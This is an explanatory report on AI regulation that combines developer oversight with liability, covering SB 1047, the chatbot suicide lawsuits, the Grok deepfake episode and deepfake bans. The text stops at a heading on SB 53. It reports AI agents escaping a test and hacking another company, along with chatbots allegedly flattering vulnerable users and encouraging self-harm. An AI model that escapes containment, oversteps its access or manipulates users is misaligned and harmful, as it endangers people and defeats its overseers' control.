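# AI regulation that combines oversight of developers with liability for harmful outputs

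## Two ways to make developers careful: safety checks and liability

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the law governing how companies build, sell and use AI systems. Much recent lawmaking concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The few companies that train them, called frontier developers, spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars doing so.

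Governments have two main ways of making AI developers careful. Oversight requires developers to act before anything goes wrong, by publishing a safety plan, letting outsiders check their work, or obtaining permission. Under liability, whoever is legally responsible for a harm must compensate the people who suffered it, and the prospect of paying gives developers a reason to prevent the harm.

The United States, the European Union and China all use some safety checks and some liability, but combine them differently. California's Senate Bill 1047, an early American attempt to put both into one statute, was vetoed in September 2024. As Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) recount in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the bill would have required frontier developers to submit safety plans. It would also have let the state's attorney general seek damages if a developer's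 failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

### Developers, deployers and users

Usually, a developer trains an AI model, a deployer such as a bank or a pharmacy uses the model in its own service, and a user types in the request. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot recommends a lethal dose. The developer may have trained the model badly, the pharmacy may have ignored the developer's warnings, or the customer may have tricked the chatbot into giving the answer. The law has to specify which of them must take precautions and which must pay for the harm.

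Lawmakers have differed on who should bear these duties. Texas House Bill 1709, under consideration until March 2025, would have placed them on developers, distributors and all business users except small ones. Each would have had to write risk plans and impact assessments for any system that materially affected a person's access to jobs, credit, insurance and the like. SB 1047 put its main duties on developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that liability proposals of that kind would make developers answer for harm that their customers do to third parties. There are practical reasons for this, though it may seem unfair to the developer. A criminal who uses a model to attack a power grid will never be able to pay for the damage. Ball and Ramakrishnan also observe that when the danger comes from the model itself, it arose in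 training, and users can seldom detect it or do much about it.

### Four degrees of oversight

Disclosure is the lightest form of oversight. The developer publishes its safety framework (its written plan for finding and reducing severe risks) or its test results, and readers assess them as best they can. Registration requires the developer to notify a public authority, often with supporting documents, but does not require the authority's approval.

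A third-party auditor may check only whether a developer follows its own framework, in which case a company with a weak framework can pass easily, or may judge whether the framework is good enough. Licensing is stricter still, because the activity is illegal until an authority permits it, as with medicines and aircraft. It gives the government the decision to release a model, which disclosure and registration leave to the developer.

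Ball and Ramakrishnan mention some of the many steps in between, such as rules that would make a developer appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or consult independent auditors before its riskiest decisions. They put nuclear power at the far end, with its operating licenses for each site, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, expect that voluntary certification would help somewhat but would probably not be enough without government enforcement. They leave open whether licensing is feasible yet and how liability should fit alongside it.

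### Negligence, strict liability, product liability and bans

The two basic rules of liability differ in what the injured party must show. *Liability for Accidents* (2008), a dictionary entry by the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell, describes negligence as the dominant rule. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if its care fell below the standard that the court sets. If a developer releases a coding agent without testing whether it will break into other computers, and the agent wipes a hospital's records, the hospital can win a negligence suit only by showing that a reasonable developer would have run the tests.

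Under strict liability, the hospital would need to show only that the agent caused the loss. Careful testing would be no defense. This rule mainly applies to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

Product liability covers harm from a defective product and focuses on the product more than on the maker's conduct. For instance, parents might claim that a companion chatbot's design encouraged their child to self-harm. Such a claim can work much like strict liability or come close to negligence, depending on the jurisdiction and the kind of defect.

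An output prohibition forbids anyone to make, enable or spread a certain kind of content, such as AI-generated sexual images of real people who have not consented. Enforcement does not depend on a lawsuit, so the authorities can punish a breach even if no victim comes forward.

### Covering the model or the company

Laws on frontier AI need a threshold that separates a handful of large companies from everyone else who trains a model. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Critics replied that computing gets cheaper every year, so ordinary models would eventually exceed the threshold. The legislature then added a second condition, which was that the computing had to cost at least $100 million. Other laws use the company's annual revenue, and usually reserve their heavier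 duties for the larger firms.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company rather than the model. They argue, in part, that training compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to a different style of training and to extra computation when answering. The smaller o1-mini could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Compute is also hard to count, because it is unclear whether the total should include a training run that failed and had to restart, or the computation that produced synthetic training data. States could adopt different counting rules, and a developer could arrange its accounting to stay just under the threshold.

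The argument also covers risks that do not lie in any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. Two models that are harmless alone might be dangerous together. A law that applies only once a model shows dangerous traits would not help either, since it would give developers a reason not to look for those traits.

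Their sample statute would therefore cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A company could try to split itself up to stay below that figure, but courts have long experience of disregarding such arrangements, and with so few companies at the frontier, the split would be easy to notice. A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models from small firms, which a spending threshold would miss. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They consider a compromise in which training one large model would bring a company under the law, and its duties would then extend to everything risky it does.

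### When each tool works

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) gives the standard account of when to use liability and when to use regulation. The paper, which is not about AI, identifies four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue the injurer, and what each system costs to run.

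Liability usually makes better use of knowledge than regulation does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which tends to know its own activity better than an official does. As Shavell explains in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), a regulator who cannot see each firm's circumstances has to set one standard for all. That standard demands too much of the safer firms and too little of the more dangerous ones. Liability's advantage can disappear where risks are technical and the regulator has better experts. With frontier AI, the developer may not know the risks either. Anderljung and colleagues stress that nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation, gives this as a reason to doubt that liability alone would make developers bear the risk. Legal scholars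 are divided on this.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when a company could cause more harm than it could pay for in damages. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and even big firms can be in this position. A judgment-proof company has too little reason to prevent the largest accidents because it cannot lose more than it has. Studies of environmental liability found strong evidence of this effect, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025).

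Liability also weakens if the injurer may never face a lawsuit. Shavell gives the example of lung cancer, which appears decades after its cause and might come from a workplace, X-rays or natural causes. Other harms are spread across so many victims that none finds it worth suing. AI raises similar problems. For example, a bank that loses money to hackers may never learn which model they used.

Liability has an advantage in running costs, because courts are needed only when someone suffers harm, whereas inspectors must be paid every year. But each individual lawsuit is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that getting one dollar to a victim through the courts costs a dollar or more in legal and other expenses.

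Shavell thought that existing law broadly followed this pattern. If a man fells a tree onto his neighbor's garage, everyone knows who did it and he can probably pay, so liability is enough. Nuclear accidents and toxic pollution call for regulation. By the same reasoning, AI harms fall into both groups. An injury to one identifiable chatbot user is like the damage to the garage, at least if the developer is rich enough to pay, while an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help is like a nuclear accident.

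### A worked example

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident. The expected harm, the probability times the damage, is $100 million. For $50 million, the developer can buy extra testing and security that cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected harm to $20 million. Society avoids $80 million in expected harm at a cost of $50 million, so the developer ought to spend the money.

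Whether it does depends on what it expects to pay. In Shavell's model a company chooses the precautions that minimize

cost of care + p × q × min(h, y),

where p is the probability of an accident, q the probability that the company is sued and has to pay, h the harm and y the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because the company cannot pay out more than it owns. Under strict liability the figures come out as follows.

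| The developer's position | Expected payments without the care | Expected payments with it | Saving | Does it spend $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full and always has to | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million | Yes |
| Has only $4 billion to lose | $40 million | $8 million | $32 million | No |
| Can pay in full, but expects to be liable half the time | $50 million | $10 million | $40 million | No |

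Even the developer with $4 billion skips the care, because it would need at least $6.25 billion at stake for the care to pay for itself. A developer with ample assets would need to expect liability in at least 62.5% of cases for the care to be worth the money.

A negligence rule changes the sums a little, because a developer that takes the required care owes nothing. If the court requires exactly this $50 million of care, the developer with $4 billion saves only $40 million by complying, which is less than the care costs, and the developer that expects to be liable half the time just breaks even. But a careful developer has too little reason to ask whether it should release the model at all, because it does not bear the $20 million of expected harm that remains. Shavell notes that courts find it hard to include such decisions, including those about research and development, in their idea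 of reasonable care.

A regulator can close the gap by ordering the developer to take the $50 million of care. Compulsory insurance can also close it, but only if the insurer can observe what the developer does. If the developer had to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would fall from $100 million to $20 million once the care was in place, so the care would again pay for itself.

Regulators make mistakes too. Suppose the regulator requires measures that cost $120 million. Even if they removed the risk entirely, they would save only $100 million in expected harm, so society would be at least $20 million worse off than with no precautions. If they only cut the chance of harm to 0.2%, the loss would be $40 million. To avoid this, the regulator needs to know what each precaution costs and how much it reduces the risk, but the developer is usually the one with that information.

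### Using both together

Each tool fails for different reasons, and Shavell found that a government should often use both. He imagined firms whose accidents would cost between $10,000 and $100,000. If the regulator acts alone, it does best by making every firm spend at least $86.12 on care. If each firm has $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the regulator can lower the minimum to $70, because the threat of lawsuits leads all but the safest firms to spend more than that. But if each firm has $60,000 in assets and victims sue only half the time, liability adds nothing and the minimum should stay at $86.12.

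Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. ("Ex post" means after the event and "ex ante" before it.) The firms in their model can pay damages and do get sued, but they cannot tell what a court will regard as reasonable care. In the 1987 working version by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, a firm that is only slightly unsure tends to take too much care, because a little extra greatly improves its chances in court. A firm that is very unsure tends to take too little, because extra care hardly changes its chances. A legal minimum raises care in both cases, so it helps when the firm is very unsure and makes matters worse when the firm is only slightly unsure. Where a minimum helps, the regulator should set it below the level that would be best if there were no lawsuits. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998),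 in a comment on the article, showed that the argument needs one further, mild assumption.

That working paper used genetic engineering, then a new technology, as its example of great uncertainty. Frontier AI is probably in the same position now, since there are few verdicts to show developers what reasonable care in training a model would be. This somewhat supports combining liability with a modest set of required precautions.

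How well the combination works depends, however, on how far obeying the rules protects a company from liability. In both models, a firm can meet the legal minimum and still be liable, which Kolstad and colleagues thought was true of American courts in the 1980s. If compliance gave complete protection, a firm would have no reason to do more than the minimum, and setting the minimum too low would be a serious mistake. Compliance usually doesn't give complete protection. A drug manufacturer, for example, must test a drug and obtain a license before selling it, and can still face product liability claims afterwards.

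It helps to ask the same four questions about every AI law, lawsuit and incident. Who does the law check? What must they do before harm occurs? Who pays or faces punishment afterwards? And do the safety checks and the liability affect each other, for instance because passing an audit protects a developer in court, or because breaking its safety plan counts against it?

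## Lawsuits over chatbots and bans on sexual deepfakes

American courts have dealt with harmful AI output mainly in lawsuits over chatbot conversations. Many of the plaintiffs are families who blame a chatbot for a suicide. They rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, because no statute on chatbots existed when the first of them sued. By contrast, lawmakers have banned people from sharing fake sexual images and, in some places, from making them or supplying the tools to make them.

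### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, shortly after he turned 14, Sewell Setzer III of Florida began using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk with AI characters. He grew attached to one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. He killed himself in February 2024. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* summarizes the complaint, which alleges that his mental health declined severely soon after he started using the app and that the program presented itself as a real person and even a lover.

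His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Her lawyers call it the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company. She named the developer, Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology.

She sued mainly for design defect, failure to warn and negligence. The design-defect claim was that the company could have built a safer app, for example one that checked ages or whose characters did not pretend to be human. The failure-to-warn claim was that the company knew, or should have known, of a danger to children and did not tell them or their parents. The negligence claim was that a reasonable company would not have released the app in that condition to teenagers.

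In January 2025, the company asked the court to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then give her a remedy. The company relied heavily on the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. FIRE, a free-speech organization, points out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that this defense has defeated similar suits against other media for decades, and it considers the judge's treatment of the issue cursory.

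On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. The Free Speech Center reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive that output. She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. According to Futurism, she allowed the product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, Google and both founders.

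Conway's ruling on whether an app is a product has probably mattered more to later plaintiffs. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and software companies often argue that they provide a service or publish ideas. Conway held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from the app's design, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. The law firm Winston & Strawn reads the decision the same way.

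The line between design and expression is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is a design choice, or to a single cruel sentence, which is expression. But many of the alleged harms involve both. If a company trains a chatbot to agree with its users, and the chatbot then agrees with a boy that his life is hopeless, the training is design and the agreement is expression. A defendant will say that the plaintiff is really suing over the words, and the plaintiff will reply that the training predictably produced them. Conway did not have to resolve this because she was ruling only on what Garcia had alleged.

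No higher court reviewed the decision, and a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the app was defective or caused the boy's death. A settlement sets no precedent and is weak evidence about the merits, because a company may settle a strong claim to avoid a large verdict or a weak one to avoid the publicity of a trial.

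*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the ruling would attract more lawsuits, and it may well have. The post left open whether such early wins would give plaintiffs false hope or destroy the AI industry.

### Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated ChatGPT cases

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them. They sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

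Showing that a safer version was feasible helps a plaintiff win a design-defect claim. The Raines alleged that OpenAI already used technology in its chatbot to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

In its response, filed that November, OpenAI mainly disputed causation. The company said that ChatGPT had told the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the filing's conclusion that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

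In California, the family must show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the boy's death, not that it was the only one. His earlier illness makes that harder to prove, but it also made him the kind of user safeguards are meant to protect. The 100 referrals can support either side, because they suggest both that OpenAI had taken some care and that its system had repeatedly detected the danger while the conversation went on.

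OpenAI also blamed misuse. Its terms required minors to have a parent's consent and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards. This defense is weaker than it may sound, because a manufacturer has to plan for foreseeable misuse, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some teenagers will ignore the terms. A jury could still reduce an award because of the user's own conduct.

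On February 3, 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court grouped the Raines' case with 11 others and halted all 12 until a judge could take charge of them (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, while the Raines opposed it. Having one judge handle all the cases can avoid inconsistent rulings and repeated work, but a family whose case is far advanced may have to wait for the rest.

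The petition for coordination shows that plaintiffs now frame such claims mostly around a chatbot's features rather than particular sentences it produced. These features are a memory that accumulates intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery, a push to keep the conversation going, and round-the-clock availability. Conway had left this approach open. Garcia (2025) made a similar complaint to the Senate Judiciary Committee, describing a memory that captures a psychiatric profile of children. The petitioners' lawyers conceded a "paucity of appellate authority" on chatbot harm.

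In August 2026, a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman was still approving the lawyers who would lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft was by then also a defendant. Neither Garcia nor Raine has reached a trial verdict.

The nearest test of the design theory came in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their apps and awarded a young woman $6 million. The verdict shows that jurors can accept a design claim even when the harm came through content. But unlike a chatbot's developer, which trained the system that wrote the words, a social media company mostly distributes what other people write.

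The difference also affects the defense under Section 230, a 1996 US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have refused to extend this protection to chatbots, and concludes that AI companies have fewer defenses than social media companies had. Appeals courts may still rule differently.

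### Suits over violence, medical advice and safety claims

Suits over violence are harder for plaintiffs because a third person chose to commit the crime. In one of the coordinated cases, the bank serving as Suzanne Adams's executor alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her and then himself. OpenAI can't argue that her estate agreed to its terms or that she misused the chatbot, but the bank must still link the chatbot's design to the murder.

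In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a related federal suit over the same deaths. His reason, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), was that the state case would not resolve all the claims. He decided where the claims should proceed and did not rule on whether they were sound.

In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI replied that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man who died there argued in response that free speech does not protect the company's conduct.

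The first of those defenses depends on what a company knew. Families have also sued over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account for violent content months earlier but had not told the police. If courts hold that such knowledge creates a duty to warn, developers that monitor their users closely could face more liability than those that do not. A court could avoid that perverse result by asking what a reasonable developer would have monitored.

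Most suits seek money after the fact, but a judge can also order a company to act. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fed his delusions about her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May. The order was temporary and applied to one user, whose account OpenAI had already suspended.

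Medical advice from chatbots has also led to lawsuits. A Florida pastor blames ChatGPT for a delay in treatment that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. They argue that the chatbot was in effect practicing medicine without a license.

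State governments are suing on a legal theory that partly avoids the need to prove causation. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. A state can often win a deception case by proving that the claims were misleading, without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

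These complaints also address a developer's safety promises. They cite an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and insufficient testing before new releases. Iowa added a count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If the states win, a voluntary promise could become enforceable once a company advertises it. The danger is that companies would promise less, unless another law required them to publish a plan.

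Private suits have also continued. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that helps represent many of the families, announced three new cases in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Such filings show that lawyers consider the claims worth bringing, but not that the claims are right.

### A claim against a company that cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The bankruptcy illustrates the judgment-proof problem, because the company had faced the sort of claim that liability should handle well, with identifiable victims, a known defendant and a written record of what the chatbot said.

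Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had more than $50 million in debt. In early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app in the bankruptcy auction with a bid of just over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a license to some of the technology for $20 million. The court must still approve both deals, and a hearing is due on December 7 and 8.

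Together the two deals are worth a little over $52 million, about six months of losses. The company has asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms gets the app without the old debts, and people with claims against the old company must seek payment from the proceeds of the sale.

In a bankruptcy, lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are generally paid first. People with injury claims usually share what is left with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. If $10 million remained for creditors who were owed $60 million in total, a family among them with a $6 million judgment would receive $1 million. A family whose suit had not reached judgment would first have to establish what its claim was worth.

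Character Technologies had far more to lose before August 2024, when Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology, rehire its founders and buy out its investors. Garcia sued two months later. Conway's decision to let the claims against Google and the founders proceed mattered because Garcia could otherwise have collected damages only from what remained at the company.

The company's monthly losses suggest that its product cost far more to run and develop than it earned, so the lawsuits should not be blamed for destroying it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The threat of liability added to the financial problems. It may also have encouraged the company to bar minors from open-ended chats in late 2025, which would count as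 a success for liability, though it came after the deaths.

The sale has raised another problem because the assets include users' conversations. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, recounts that a character posing as a therapist promised a tester that anything she shared would stay between them. He wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company had a right to the data behind its models. Dozens of state attorneys general have objected to an unrestricted transfer. The company promises in its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that the buyer will not receive any accounts or data of users under 18.

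### A suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought a much broader case in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

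The suit uses a consumer law as a substitute for a licensing system. California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and order companies to return money, but it does not provide damages. The plaintiffs therefore do not have to wait until a catastrophe kills people, but they do have to persuade a judge that building the models is itself an unfair practice.

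That will be difficult. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can meet this test by spending resources to counter a practice, so the nonprofits may qualify. But a judge would then need to define a frontier model, decide what safety evidence is enough, and supervise five companies without the expert staff of a regulator. Courts are often reluctant to make economic policy of that kind.

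The best argument for the suit is that even these companies may be unable to pay the damages from the largest accidents. But this more clearly supports having a regulator than having a judge regulate them under a general statute.

### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs. A user could reply to a woman's picture with a request to put her in a transparent bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly under her post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

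X limited the feature to paying users on January 9, 2026, which did little to help the people pictured. On January 14, after several governments had acted, it said it would stop Grok from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 10 and 11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia | Blocked access to Grok |
| January 12 | Ofcom, the British online safety regulator | Opened an investigation of X |
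| January 14 | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI, and two days later demanded that it stop |
| January 26 | European Commission | Opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms |
| February 3 | Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices in a wider criminal investigation |
| February 17 | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Opened an inquiry into the use of personal data |

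The responses came faster than the chatbot lawsuits had progressed, because nobody had to prove what the images had led anyone to do. Ofcom and the European Commission could also use existing laws, though these applied to X as a platform more than to xAI as a developer. Ofcom acknowledged that the British Online Safety Act does not cover every chatbot. The regulator would have had less power over Grok if it had produced the same images privately for the users who requested them.

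The images also led to private suits. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January over sexualized pictures of her. But most victims were unlikely to have a claim worth pursuing. Many of the people who requested the images were anonymous, and the harm to each victim, however distressing, might not justify the cost of a lawsuit. Shavell's analysis suggests using regulation in such cases.

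### From banning the image to banning the tool

The main US law on sexual deepfakes is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI fakes that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real picture. For a fake of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that harm resulted, and the act exempts matters of public concern. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of an adult and three for images of a child. Threatening to publish such images is also a crime.

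Since May 19, 2026, the act's second part has required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. A platform that removes an image in good faith is protected from liability even if the image turns out to be lawful. Critics fear that this encourages platforms to remove images before checking whether they are lawful, since they gain nothing by keeping a lawful one up.

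The removal duty took effect too late for the Grok episode, and it would have solved only part of the problem. A victim has to find the image and ask for its removal, and thousands of people may have seen it by then. The act also defines intimate images by nudity or sexual conduct, so it does not cover many of the bikini pictures. It does not require developers to prevent their models from making the images.

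British law goes further, covering the creation of fake intimate images as well as their sharing. In England and Wales, sharing such an image without consent has been a crime since January 31, 2024. On February 6, 2026, after the Grok episode, the government brought into force an offense of creating such an image of an adult, or asking someone else to create it. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the maker wanted to humiliate anyone. The definition of an intimate image is broader than the American one because it can cover a person shown in underwear. The government also moved to criminalize the supply of "nudification" tools, which are designed to undress people in photographs.

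In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU member states agreed to add a ban on sexual deepfake tools to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The agreement forbids putting an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safety measures against such use, and it forbids deployers to use a system for these purposes. Companies had until December 2, 2026, to comply under the agreement. Fines for forbidden practices under the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

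Suppose a student uses an app to make a realistic nude picture of an adult classmate and posts it on a social network. Under the American act, the student may be prosecuted and the network must remove the picture on request, but the app's maker has no duty. In England, the student would have committed a crime even without posting the picture. Under the EU's ban, the company that sold the app would also be breaking the law.

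### Why other harmful outputs are harder to ban

A legislature can describe a sexual deepfake fairly precisely as a fabricated sexual picture of a recognizable person who did not consent. The wrong is complete when someone makes or shares the picture, so nobody has to trace how it led to an injury. A ban also has few downsides, because almost no one has a legitimate need for realistic pictures of this kind.

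Bad advice, unlike a sexual deepfake, can't be identified from its content alone. The same schedule for reducing epilepsy medication might be right for a patient whose doctor has approved the change and fatal for another. A law that banned all chatbot advice about medication would also block the answers that send people to the hospital in time. If the law banned only harmful advice, a court would have to decide afterward whether the answer had been reasonable, which is roughly what negligence law already does.

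Dangerous technical help raises a similar difficulty. A program that finds a flaw in a hospital's network is useful to both the hospital's security team and an extortionist, and the request may not show which of them is asking. Some requests, such as those for detailed help with making a pathogen more contagious, have so little legitimate use that a developer can refuse nearly all of them. For many requests between these and ordinary programming, the harm depends on who is asking and what they do next.

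Under free speech law, too, a narrow ban on realistic sexual deepfakes probably has a better chance of surviving than a ban on dangerous advice. American courts are suspicious of laws that forbid speech because of its content, and information about medicines or computer security has obvious value. Laws against publishing real intimate images without consent have survived several challenges in state supreme courts, partly because they are narrow and protect privacy. Bans on fakes are less certain to survive, since fakes reveal nothing true about the victim.

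An AI model cannot determine from a photograph whether the person who uploaded it is its subject, or whether the subject consented to a sexual image. A developer can avoid this problem by blocking requests to undress anyone who looks real, though this also blocks some lawful uses. Tools are harder to regulate than images. A government can ban a nudification app, which has only one purpose, but Grok was a general image editor that could also remove a stranger from a holiday photograph. The EU negotiators dealt with such systems by requiring reasonable safety measures. Regulators and courts will have to decide what those are, much as a court in a negligence case decides what care a developer should have taken.

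## California, New York and Illinois: from published safety plans to audits

Three American states require frontier developers to plan for catastrophes. California enacted its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025, and Illinois in July 2026. All three laws grew out of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required more than any of them.

### SB 1047 and its critics

State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training a frontier model. They would also have needed to protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

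That audit would have covered all the duties in the bill's main section, not just the developer's compliance with its own plan. One of those duties was to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, so an auditor could have reported a breach by a developer that fully followed a weak plan.

If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. These penalties would have been in addition to any damages.

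Many critics thought the danger was imaginary. Eight members of Congress from California called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, and some technology executives called them science fiction. Other critics worried about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The bill would have required the original developer to take reasonable care to prevent harm from altered copies too. Legislators limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, but this did not settle who would be responsible for the rest.

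Newsom gave different reasons for his veto. He objected that the bill covered models because they were large and expensive, though a small specialized model might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether anyone used a model in a risky setting. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes his call for rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the computer industry trade association CCIA, summarizes his objections as being that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk.

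The claim that the risks were hypothetical became harder to defend in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill would have required developers to report autonomous behavior that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. But the hack fell far short of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, so it would have been a poor test of the bill's liability provisions.

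### California's SB 53

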